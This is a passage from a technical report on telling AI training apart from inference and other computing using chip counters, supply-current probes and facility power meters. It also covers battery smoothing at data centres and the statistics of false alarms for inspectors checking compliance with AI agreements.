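Smoothing only the training steps takes less battery power. A gigawatt site with 30% drops needs about 210 MW of charging power, and a battery that size would cost $80–168 million at the two-hour price. That is two to four years of spending on electricity for filler, estimated earlier at $39 million a year. The battery would go through the equivalent of 3.6 full charges a day, so if it can handle 5,000 charges, it would last just under four years. Savings on filler alone might therefore barely cover its cost. A battery is easier to justify if it also provides backup power or helps the site get a grid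 connection sooner.

### What operators had installed by late 2026

The largest known example is at the Memphis data centres of xAI, an AI developer that SpaceX absorbed in February 2026. Quartz (2026), citing a SpaceX filing, reports that Tesla sold xAI $191 million of Megapack batteries in 2024 and $506 million in 2025.

Sources disagree about the power output of the battery at xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* gives 150 MW and describes the battery as backup for outages and periods of high demand. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists 168 Megapacks totaling 324 MW in May 2025. The higher figure may assume a two-hour discharge and the lower figure a longer one.

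A July 2026 satellite image shows 720 Megapacks at xAI's Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) places them at the second site, Colossus 2, and says neither company has confirmed the number or published the system's specifications. Based on the two power figures for Colossus 1, 720 units would supply between 640 and 1,390 MW. Eka VC's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports a gigawatt-scale Megapack installation in 2026, which fits that range.

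Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's computing equipment at 946 MW in August. If a single job used all of it and the chips fell almost to idle for 30% of each step, storage would need to charge at about 600 MW during the dips. Even by the lower estimate, the battery could charge that fast.

It is less certain that xAI uses its batteries this way. The best evidence is the Bloomberg story republished by Fortune, in which an unnamed person said that gas turbines at Colossus had developed cracks, and that batteries there help smooth the load and reduce strain on the turbines. Novaknown says the batteries could also let Colossus 2 leave the grid for four hours when the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, asks large customers to cut their draw. A battery already discharging at full power cannot supply more when the chips' draw rises, so the operator would have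 to reserve some of its power for smoothing. No public power trace shows how well the Memphis batteries smooth the load.

Rack storage may be more widespread, because NVIDIA has shipped GB300 racks since 2025, but nobody seems to have published how many are running or how much they reduce power swings across a whole site. Canary Media's *A new class of batteries helps data centers play nicely* describes newer site-level equipment, a battery-based UPS from the startup ON.Energy that is meant to protect data centres and the grid from each other's disturbances. An array is at a test site of the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

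Several of the power experts Bloomberg interviewed for the Fortune story said that new data centres still have too little smoothing equipment because developers are rushing to add computing capacity.

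## Identifying the workload from measurements on a single chip or server

Even at a site that uses batteries and capacitors to smooth its power draw, a sensor on the chip or its supply cable records every rise and fall, without other jobs mixed in. An inspector who couldn't tell training from inference there probably couldn't do so at the grid connection. Several studies have found that chip-level identification works well when operators don't hide what they are running, though it has limits that matter for a whole building.

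### How a workload classifier is built and tested

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. To build one for power traces, a researcher first cuts each recording into short windows. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) mostly uses 30-second windows starting 15 seconds apart, so a five-minute recording yields 19 windows.

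The next step reduces each window to a list of numbers called features. Some are simple, such as the average draw, the highest reading and the standard deviation. Others describe timing. Autocorrelation, for example, compares a window with a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds and is high if the load repeats at that interval. Rahman and Tajdari computed 166 features per window.

The classifier then learns which combinations of features go with which label. All the 2026 studies described here use a random forest, which consists of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest combines the trees' results. On the same features, the forest was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a simpler method that only adds up weighted features and so can't capture how they interact.

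Finally, the researcher tests the classifier on windows it has not seen. Neighbouring windows from one recording look almost alike, so a classifier can get a high score just by recognizing the recording. For a fair test, the researcher uses all the windows from one run either for training or for testing. A stricter test uses an AI model, program or type of chip that was left out of the training data.

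*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early public contest, released sensor readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a cluster of NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The task was to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training from about a minute of readings. Accuracy depended on which part of the job the readings came from. The paper's best model, a random forest, was right 93.0% of the time on readings from the middle of a job. The best result for the first minute was 83.2%, probably because loading data looks much the same for every network.

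Every job in the contest was training, so the results could not show whether sensor data can be used to tell training from inference. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced about 18,000 recordings. Recordings from the same job may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would have made the test easier than it looks.

### Counters built into the chip

Rahman and Tajdari tried to determine whether a GPU is training a model, which is the question that matters for AI governance. Once a second, they read nine counters that NVIDIA builds into its chips. The counters measure the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, and how much data the GPU sends to and receives from the rest of the server. The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, using up to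 eight GPUs at a time.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. But about 30% of the runs were disguised training, so these figures don't measure its performance on ordinary workloads.

For undisguised work, the researchers left one program at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, and accuracy averaged 97.6%. The classifier made no mistakes when it had already seen other runs of the same programs. The 97.6% figure is more useful because an inspector would often face unfamiliar programs.

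The classifier handled new hardware better. When the researchers left one GPU model at a time out of the training data, accuracy on the missing model was at least 99.4% in every case. The classifier had seen many of the same programs on other chips, so this result doesn't show how well it would handle new programs. The high accuracy also depended on training with a variety of chips. A classifier trained on a single data-centre GPU was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre GPUs, but one trained on a consumer GPU was often below 50% on them, which is no better than guessing.

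At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the classifier would wrongly flag 88 of the 2,880 separate 30-second windows that a GPU produces in a full day of serving users. If training made up 1% of all windows, about three in four flags would be false. The practical rate may be lower, because the errors probably cluster in a few programs and an inspector could wait for several flags in a row before acting.

One reading a second is too few to capture the one-second rhythm of training, so the classifier can't be using that rhythm directly. Even with five-second windows, which contain only five readings each, its accuracy was 98.15%. It probably relies on how much the nine measured quantities vary and how they change together.

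A high workload alone is not a reliable sign of training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of work other than training, mostly inference, on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. In 35% of them, the ratio was within the range for training, and prefill came especially close. This fits the earlier finding that a saturated inference server can draw nearly as much power as a training server. The version of their classifier that they propose for practical use first decides whether the work is AI. It then separates training from inference using only the shape and timing of the readings, not absolute levels such as average watts.

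### Current in the supply cable

An inspector reads the chip's counters through software that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead measured from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and recorded its output ten million times a second. The probe is a coil that senses the magnetic field of a changing current.

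The dataset has 930 five-second recordings. These cover 17 language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was an idle GPU. The classifier used 30 features that do not depend on the absolute size of the current. For language models that were not in its training data, it sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

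The clearest sign of training was the update at the end of each step, which inference doesn't have. During the update, the chip mostly moves parameters to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so the fast ripple in the current weakens.

Two design choices affect how far the result applies. The "inference" runs processed prompts but never generated answers, so the classifier had to distinguish training from prefill, the inference stage that most resembles it. That similarity makes the test harder, but the test leaves out decode and the changing mix of stages on a working server. Gargiulo and Kulp also set up the training so that every recording contained at least one complete update. At the largest batch size in Llama 3 training, each step took an estimated six seconds, so some five-second recordings of such a job would contain no update.

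Accuracy was still 94.6% at a lower sampling rate of 38,000 samples a second, because almost all of the signal lies below 20 kHz.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried to reproduce the method using the published recordings, a lower sampling rate and 25 features, and got 90.8% accuracy. Kimpson then applied the classifier to new recordings made from an H200 with the same type of probe. The classifier flagged all the ordinary training windows, none of the decode windows and 2.4% of the prefill windows.

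Disguising training lowers detection rates but reduces training throughput. Gargiulo and Kulp also published recordings of disguised training. When Kimpson added these to the examples the classifier learned from, it misclassified every prefill window as training. Improving a classifier's detection of one kind of work can therefore make it fail on another without warning.

### Checking the chip against its declared work

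Kimpson's main experiment does not need examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspector records the chip doing it, and a detector later flags anything that looks different from that recording.

The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random and gives a high score to any window that takes few splits to separate from the rest. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings would exceed it. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time on one H200, with a language model of 168 million parameters. The experiment recorded current for 23.4 hours in total.

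On a held-out test day, the detector flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. It flagged every window of ordinary training, but those windows came from earlier days that Kimpson had also used to develop the detector.

An inspector would not respond to a single flagged window, so Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are flagged. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, and the test day included no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as about six an hour.

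The recordings of declared work also have to cover more than one day. In a side experiment, Kimpson fitted a detector to about four minutes of decode. It flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days. The main detector, which was fitted to several days of recordings, did not have this problem.

Leaving out a type of work causes worse errors. Without prefill among its examples, the detector flagged every prefill window, which an inspector would notice at once. In another case, Kimpson fitted the detector to decode alone but set the threshold with both decode and idle recordings. The idle recordings were so unlike decode that the threshold rose above the scores of almost everything else. The detector then flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, and because it raised no alarms on declared work, an inspector would see no sign of the failure. Running a known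 training job from time to time would expose it.

Idle recordings were also difficult because the recorder had no filter against aliasing. An idle chip draws so little current that the resulting false low-frequency signals may have swamped the real ones. The threshold might be different with another recorder.

An alarm from this detector means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. During almost an hour of intensive non-AI computing, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The detector also flagged a run that performed the training computations but discarded every update, so current measurements can indicate the type of computing but not whether a model is learning. An operator that serves many models would have to declare each kind of work, and nobody has tested how well the method works with a long list of declared workloads.

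### Which results use power alone

| Study | Signals | Readings per second | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Power, memory use, temperature and how busy the chip is | 9 | V100 |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Power and eight other counters, including memory use and data transfer | 1 | Nine models |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | 10 million | One H200 |
| Kimpson | Supply current | 200,000 | One H200 |

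The 98.2% accuracy comes from all nine counters together, so it isn't the accuracy of power measurements alone. Only the two H200 studies use electrical measurements alone. They measured current rather than power, but the supply voltage is nearly constant, so power rises and falls with current. Kimpson's probe also missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot in the server.

Wang and colleagues recorded another set of labelled power traces, from fine-tuning and serving runs. The sensor readings are instantaneous for fine-tuning but smoothed for most serving runs, so a classifier could separate the two groups by detecting the smoothing and appear to have learned the difference between training and inference. The built-in sensors on the A100 and H100 also measure during only part of the running time, so they can miss short events.

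### Why the figures do not carry over to a building

The update that revealed training on the H200 appeared as a change in the fast ripple of one chip's current. The probe that measured it does not respond to changes slower than 34 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues expect a tamper-proof meter on a rack or a whole building to take about ten readings a second, which limits it to swings slower than 5 Hz. The two instruments therefore record frequency ranges that do not overlap.

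A faster meter would not solve this, because timing differences between racks smooth out fast ripples in a site's total power. Differences of 10 milliseconds more than halve a 20 Hz ripple and would almost eliminate one at 100 Hz, so only the slower swing from the training step remains.

That swing is largely missing from the H200 studies. A GPU training alone doesn't wait for other chips, so its power trace lacks the communication dip. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's runs included communication between chips, but on no more than eight GPUs in one machine.

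The recordings were also unusually clean. Gargiulo and Kulp ran one program at a time, in a loop, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test a server answering many users at once, whereas a building's meter records every job together. The researchers knew which programs were running and could label each second of data, but an outside inspector starts with unlabelled data from software that nobody outside the company has seen. The models were small by current standards. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 2,400 times as many parameters as Kimpson's.

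The equipment between the chip and the meter also affects the meter's reading. Rahman and Tajdari measured this effect on a small scale by plugging a desktop computer with one GPU into a meter at the wall socket. During undisguised work, the GPU's own power reading explained 80% of the variation at the socket, with a typical error of 38 W. The rest came from the computer's processor, fans and power supply. An AI data centre has far more equipment between its chips and the meter, including energy storage that operators install to remove the swings in power.

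## Telling training from inference at a facility's meter

At a building's meter, the main sign of training is a swing in power draw that repeats with every training step. An inspector has to find that swing within the building's total power draw, but many meters remove it from the data they record.

### What averaging does to the swing

A meter that reports averages flattens any cycle that is short compared with its averaging interval. If the interval lasts T seconds, a smooth wave of frequency f shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

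|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

The 100,000-chip site from the earlier examples has a 1 Hz wave with an amplitude of 15.5 MW. Half-second averages record 0.64 of that amplitude, or 9.9 MW. With one-second averages, each reading covers exactly one cycle, so all the readings are the same and the wave doesn't appear in the record. A job that runs at 0.9 steps per second doesn't quite fit the one-second interval, but only 11% of its wave's amplitude remains.

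A billing meter averages over 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. For a 0.9 Hz cycle, πfT is about 2,545. A sine is never larger than one, so at most 1/2,545 of the wave, or about 0.0004, remains after averaging. The 15.5 MW wave becomes at most about 6 kW on an average load of 91 MW, and a few cooling fans switching on would hide it. Utilities' scheduling records are little better, because utilities compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues.

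A meter is limited by how often it reports as well as by how long it averages. A meter that averages over a tenth of a second but stores only one reading every five seconds still can't record a one-second cycle. Meta's stored rack readings have both limits.

The recorders that NERC recommended in its May 2026 alert may not help either. They record at high resolution only when triggered, and a training job whose power draw swings steadily for weeks might never trigger them.

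### What slow data still show

Fifteen-minute data show how much power a site draws, how the draw changes over the day and when it stops for long periods.

Power level alone reveals little about a facility's workload. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, calculates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW continuously. A utility would notice such a load but could not distinguish it from that of any other large data centre. The survey cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. For 1,000 chips, there could be as many as 30,000 similar sites. Power data are more useful when combined with satellite images, because a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse may draw far more power than a warehouse would.

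The shape of a site's power draw over the day is better evidence. In the earlier comparison, the site serving users averaged 60 MW and peaked at 71 MW in the afternoon, while the training site's draw stayed level. But a site running a long queue of batch inference also has a level draw.

Long interruptions also show up in 15-minute averages. If a crash takes the example site down to 10 MW for 150 seconds, one average falls from 91 to about 78 MW. An 8.9-second checkpoint lowers it by only 0.7 MW, which is easy to miss. A load that is flat for weeks apart from a few deep drops fits one large training job well. This pattern doesn't prove that the site is training, but it would justify installing a faster meter.

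### Following a rhythm that drifts

With a fast enough meter, training can show up as a tall, narrow spike in the power spectrum of a long recording, provided the frequency of the training steps stays constant. In a real job, a slow chip or a congested network link can change the step time for seconds or hours, which spreads the spike over many frequencies.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026) solves this problem with a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also track faint signals whose frequency changes. The method processes five minutes of readings at a time.

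First, the software subtracts the average power and cuts the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. It then computes a power spectrum for each frame. Sixteen seconds of data can distinguish frequencies about 0.06 Hz apart, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.

Next, it works out how far each bin stands out from the rest of its own frame. If S is the power in a bin and M is the median of the 23 bins in that frame, the bin's contrast is

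L = ln(S / M)

A bin at the median scores zero, and a bin at 20 times the median scores 3. The score compares bins within one frame, so a general rise in the site's load doesn't look like a rhythm.

The software then looks for the best path through the 36 frames, choosing one bin in each. A path earns the contrast of every bin it passes through and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames. Its score is

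V = (total contrast − total number of bins moved) / 36

Suppose the spike from a training job has a contrast of 3 and drifts by one bin in every frame. A path that follows the spike gains 3 points and loses 1 in each frame, so it scores about 2 per frame. A path that stays in its starting bin soon gains about zero. In a recording without a rhythm, some bins are high by chance, but they are scattered, so the penalties for jumping between them cancel most of the points gained.

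There are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, finds the best path in fewer than 20,000 comparisons by working forward through the frames and keeping only the best path that ends in each bin.

Finally, the software compares V with a threshold. Even pure noise has a best path, so the threshold can't be zero. Kimpson and colleagues simulated recordings of sites without a large training run and set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings would exceed it, which gave about 0.91. One of their inference examples scored 0.73, below the threshold.

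### Results in simulation

The simulated training site gave 90% of its peak AI power to one large run, based on Ko and Zhu's load model. Four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The comparison site replaced the large run with inference but kept the small jobs, so a false alarm here means flagging a site that has no *large* run. Kimpson and colleagues made 200 five-minute recordings of each kind of site.

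The tracker flagged every training recording when the step frequency was steady or drifted by 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation). It flagged 99% of them when the drift was 0.8 Hz and 96% when it was 1.5 Hz.

A simpler test, which looks for the tallest spike in a spectrum built from 51-second segments, detected 98% of steady jobs. Its detection rate fell to 59% when the frequency drifted by only 0.1 Hz, and to 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test never detected more than 3%, because it requires an exactly regular rhythm and step length ordinarily varies.

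How much drift to expect at a real site is less clear. The daily temperature effect Meta reported is much smaller than the drifts tested here, but failing hardware can cut a job's speed by tens of percent. A drift of 0.1 to 0.4 Hz is therefore plausible for a job on failing hardware. The 1.5 Hz case is better read as a stress test.

Kimpson and colleagues also compared the tracker with an approximation to the best possible test, which is given the exact average spectra of both kinds of site. That test flagged every training recording. The tracker's detection rate was within four percentage points of this without being given those averages, so a better method of analysing the same spectra would improve detection only slightly in these simulations.

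The researchers set the 1% false-alarm rate by letting at most 2 of the 200 comparison recordings exceed the threshold. With so few recordings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

### The slowest meter that works

The tracker also gives a practical answer to how fast a meter has to be.

| Readings per second | Averaging interval | Training recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 100% |
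| 2 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

A meter therefore needs to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Phasor measurement units are fast enough, but control-room telemetry is too slow.

Two readings a second is too few to record a job at 1.3 steps a second correctly, but the tracker still finds such jobs because aliasing makes the 1.3 Hz cycle appear at 0.7 Hz, which is inside the search range. Detecting a job doesn't require its true frequency. At that reading rate, a well-designed meter would filter out the 1.3 Hz cycle to prevent aliasing. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

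### Three false alarms a day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a site with no large training run would set off the tracker about three times a day, too often for an inspector to send a team each time. Roughly 94% of such sites would set it off at least once a day. If the true rate were at the low end of the range above, a site would have about one false alarm a day, and at the high end about ten.

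The simplest remedy is to count the flags. If windows were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 sites that do no training would receive ten or more flags in a day, while an undisguised training site would receive at least 276. This method is easy to explain to the operator of a flagged site, but the inspector has to fix the observation period in advance, because checking every hour and stopping when the count seems high would raise the false-alarm rate.

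Kimpson and colleagues prefer a test that the inspector can stop at any time. It compares each window with 5,000 simulated windows from sites without a large run. If n of those score at least as high as the new window, then

p = (n + 1) / 5,001

so a small p means an unusually strong rhythm. The test turns this into a multiplier,

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies together the values from all the windows so far. It raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

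| Share of comparison windows that score as high | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| None of the 5,000 | 35 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 25% | 1 |
| All | 0.5 |

At a site with no training run, the multiplier averages one, so the running product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the game lasts. A single false flag may multiply the product by five, but about eight ordinary windows bring it back down. Two windows that beat all 5,000 comparisons take it to 1,250, which is above 1,000, so the test can catch an obvious training run in ten minutes.

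In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms. This rate of 0.15% is consistent with the intended 0.1%, although the true rate could be as high as 0.44%. An operator who hides training can escape many five-minute checks, but a day of monitoring caught at least 87% of even the best-hidden simulated runs.

The guarantee covers one continuous test, but an inspector would probably have to restart it. At an innocent site the product shrinks by about 18% in a typical window, so after a month it is extremely small. If a large training run then began, it would take more than a day and a half to bring the product up to 1,000, even with perfect scores. Restarting the test every morning avoids this delay, but each new test has its own one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm.

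### A thousand sites, ten of them training

The value of an alarm also depends on how rare training is. Suppose an inspectorate monitors 1,000 sites, of which ten are running a large training job, and nobody is hiding anything.

| What counts as an alarm | Training sites flagged | Other sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-minute check | 10 | 10 | About half |
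| Any flag during a day | 10 | 935 | 1% |
| The day-long test | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| The day-long test, if ten other sites have a load that looks like training | 10 | 11 | 48% |

So with a 1% false-alarm rate, roughly half of the sites flagged in a single check are innocent. Flagging every site with at least one alarm in a day is nearly useless. The day-long test does much better. But if its true false-alarm rate were 0.44%, it would flag about four innocent sites instead of one, and the share of flagged sites that were correctly flagged would fall to about 70%.

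Restarting the test daily would produce about one false alarm a day across the other 990 sites, or about 360 a year. An inspectorate might accept that rate if each alarm led to a phone call, but the threshold would have to be much higher if it led to a shutdown order. An obvious training run could easily pass a threshold of a million, which needs only four windows that beat all the comparisons.

In the last row, ten sites have a regular cycle in their load for reasons unrelated to training. More data don't help with these sites because the cycle appears in every window, whereas random errors average out over a day of readings. Nobody has measured how common such sites are, though this matters more to an inspectorate than whether the tracker detects 96% or 100% of training runs.

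### How well the simulation matches a real site

All these results come from simulated power; like Ko and Zhu, Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. They plan a test with many GPUs and an outside meter but don't yet have the equipment. They did measure a single A100, where the step rhythm changed a draw of about 370 W by only a few watts. A single chip's power has no communication dip, so this measurement is weak evidence about what a meter would record for a whole building.

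The simulation also assumes that the power signal passes unchanged from the chips to the meter. The detection rate fell by at most two percentage points when the equipment in between removed half of the swing around the step frequency, but it fell to between 45% and 63% when the equipment removed 90% or more near 1 Hz. Finding out which case is realistic would require measuring power at the chips and at the building's meter at the same time.

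The search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz is a bigger concern. It includes two of the step frequencies estimated earlier for Llama 3 (0.65 and 0.33 Hz) but not the third (0.16 Hz). A job at 0.16 Hz might still set off the tracker, because its second harmonic, at twice the step frequency, is more than half as large as the first and falls just inside the range. The production trace that Jensen and colleagues used is harder to detect, because its largest dips come every 22 seconds and a 16-second frame doesn't contain a full cycle.

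An inspector can search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A frame long enough to hold 16 of the 22-second cycles, as current frames do for a 1 Hz job, would last almost six minutes, and 36 overlapping frames would take about 1.8 hours. That wait is not a serious problem when a training run lasts for months, but the published detection rates don't apply to such a search.

The inference model is the weakest part. Ko and Zhu didn't provide one, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own from descriptions of how serving software works. Nobody has compared it with measurements from an inference site. The model combines a steady base load at half of peak power with large random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz and a short burst of prefill about every 12 seconds.

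They deliberately made the fluctuations large so that inference would be a noisy background. In effect, they treated the whole site as one server. On a 100 MW site, the random part would have a standard deviation of about 36 MW, compared with about 0.3 MW in the earlier estimate for 12,500 independent servers.

This may make false alarms look rarer than they would be, even though it seems to make the test harder. The tracker responds to a signal's contrast with the background rather than its size, so noisy inference hides the small jobs at the comparison site. In Ko and Zhu's model, a fine-tuning job's power drops by about 80% in each cycle. At a 100 MW site, each of the four fine-tuning jobs would draw about 1.25 MW and produce a regular wave of nearly 0.4 MW. The simulated inference would hide that wave, but against real inference that fluctuates by 0.3 MW, mostly slowly, it could stand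 out clearly and set off the tracker.

For these reasons, an inspector shouldn't reuse the simulated threshold. Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for each site, using either recordings made when the site is known not to be training or artificial recordings derived from the site's data. The first method, like Kimpson's single-chip monitor, depends on having a recording that contains no training. A site's false alarms may also cluster, since the same background job can run for weeks. The day-long test assumes that windows are independent, so the inspector would need enough days of data to check how far the site departs from that assumption.

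### Other loads with a training-like rhythm

An alarm from the tracker means that the site's load has a persistent rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested how specific this is by simulating five loads that don't train a model:

- a training program that discards every update
- a program that computes gradients but never applies them
- a non-AI program that alternates between heavy and light work
- a power controller that switches up and down at 0.4 Hz
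- inference whose requests arrive in regular waves, 0.9 times a second

They scored the five loads with three classifiers that used eight features or the shape of the power curve. These classifiers had separated ordinary simulated training from inference without a mistake. Each classifier flagged each of the five loads in at least 97% of recordings.

This is strong evidence that a rhythm in the power draw can't prove training, but it doesn't show how often classifiers would misjudge real sites. The researchers made the first three loads by reusing the training model with little or no change, so the classifiers could hardly have told them apart from training. The same set included a loosely synchronized training run, which two of the three classifiers identified as training only about half the time.

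If two programs produce the same power curve, no classifier, however good, can tell them apart from that curve alone. A faster meter might separate some pairs, but it wouldn't separate training from a program that runs the same steps and discards every update.

The power controller has a real counterpart in the chip's own power management, which produced a cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz on the single A100 whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized and their cycles largely cancel out. The cycle from a single controller for a whole building's power supply would not cancel out in this way.

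Inference that runs in regular cycles is a more likely source of false alarms. Servers that do only prefill under constant heavy load, or a batch job that evaluates a model on thousands of similar questions, may repeat the same cycle of computing and data transfer. The groups of equal-length answers described earlier cycled at about 0.1 Hz, below the search range, but shorter answers would cycle faster. Even then, the building's meter would record a strong rhythm only if many servers ran their cycles in sync.

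Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by listing the frequencies that their own instruments produce and ignoring signals that match. An inspector could make such a list for each data centre, but would need access to the site and its equipment. NERC suggests that planners ask for a declaration of a site's uses, which would also help. If an operator declares only inference but the load has a steady 1 Hz rhythm, the inspector can ask what causes it.

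### Small runs that the rules allow

An agreement on AI would probably ban or restrict only training runs above a certain size. A site could be allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, and the tracker would detect the rhythms of those runs too. The inspector would have to work out how large a run is, which is much harder than detecting it.

An inspector could not reliably estimate the number of chips in a job from the size of its power swing. A 30 MW swing could come from 100,000 one-kilowatt chips whose power drops by 30%, or from about 33,000 whose power drops by 90%. To distinguish these cases, the inspector would need to know how well the job overlaps communication with computing, which depends on the operator's software.

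A facility's total energy use gives only a rough indication of how much computing it has done. Every calculation uses energy, but the amount per operation depends on the type of calculation and on how the chip is running, so the same number of megawatt-hours is consistent with very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing a perfect power meter could fail to rule out.

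With measurements from A100s, the upper limit on undeclared work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at its declared settings, so an inspector with only the meter could rule out almost nothing. This limit assumes that every uncertainty takes its least helpful value at once. A schedule designed to match the declared energy still left room for undeclared work of at least 0.41 times the capacity. With much greater access, including the right to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the inspector could reduce the upper limit to about 0.06.

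A ban on all synchronized training at a site would therefore be much easier to check with a meter than a cap on the size of each run. To check a cap, the inspector would need other evidence, such as job records or access to the chips.

### When smoothing removes the signal

Inspectors want to detect the same power swings that utilities want to eliminate. As more grid companies limit these swings, more training sites will smooth their load to comply. Staggering the starts of several jobs, as Zhu and colleagues propose, can also weaken their combined rhythm. The lack of a rhythm at the grid connection will then be weak evidence that a site isn't training, and it won't be a sign of bad faith.

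However, smoothing that satisfies a utility doesn't always defeat the tracker. Jensen and colleagues designed a rack battery, EasyRider, that limits changes in the rack's grid draw to 10% of its rated power per second. The battery starts to smooth at a frequency equal to that limit divided by 2π, or about 0.016 Hz, and its effect grows in proportion to frequency. At 1 Hz, about one sixty-third of the swing reaches the grid. If every rack at the example site had this battery, the 15.5 MW wave would shrink to about 0.25 MW.

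A wave that small is negligible for the grid, but an inspector might still detect it. The simulated meter's random error is about 0.5% of its average reading, which would be 0.46 MW at this site. That error is spread over all frequencies, while the wave is concentrated near one, so in a 16-second frame with 20 readings a second, the wave would still have roughly ten times as much power as the meter's noise in the same frequency bin. Cooling equipment and other loads might hide the wave. The battery also changes the balance between low and high frequencies, so the inspector would need a new threshold. Nobody has tested the tracker on a load smoothed in this way.

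If storage removes the swing completely, a meter at the grid connection can't detect it, but the swing remains on the computing side of the storage. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter there or adding a second one. The inspector could also meter the storage itself, which charges and discharges once every training step.

The best position depends on what does the smoothing.

| What smooths the load | Where a meter can still record the swing |
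|---|---|
| Battery at the site's boundary | On the battery, or between it and the building |
| Battery for a row of racks | On the battery, or on the cables to the racks |
| Battery or capacitors inside the rack | Inside the rack, between the storage and the chips |
| Filler work or a power floor on the chips | Nowhere outside the chips, if it fills the dips completely |

With a site battery, the inspector still needs only one or two meters, and they can stay well away from the computers. Storage inside the racks, which NVIDIA now builds into its power supplies, is harder to monitor. A 100 MW site has about 500 racks of 200 kW each. Even if the inspector monitored only a sample, the meters would sit inside equipment that the operator's staff open for repairs, which weakens the main argument for using an outside power meter.

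## Telling AI from cryptocurrency mining and other computing, and reading mixed loads

A flat load at the grid connection could come from a cryptocurrency mine or from a training site that smooths its power swings. A regular rhythm could come from a scientific simulation rather than from training. An inspector therefore has to consider other large users of electricity, including those that share a building with AI.

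### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining machines guess numbers, run each guess through a fixed calculation and check whether the result earns a reward. No machine has to wait for another, so a mine has nothing like a training step, and its draw should hardly change from one second to the next. A NERC white paper, cited in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony* (Eubanks, 2025), filed with Missouri's utility regulator, describes mines' power use as "more stable" than that of data centres. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) similarly contrasts mines with the sudden spikes of AI.

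Metered data from Texas support these general descriptions over longer periods. Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, obtained the hourly load of a group of large mines in one part of the state during 2022. It averaged 371 MW, with a standard deviation of 71 MW and a skewness of −3.57, which means long stretches near full power and a few deep drops. A load of 390 MW for 94% of the hours and 100 MW for the other 6% would have about the same three statistics. The real load was less regular because it combined several firms, included a little other demand and grew during the year.

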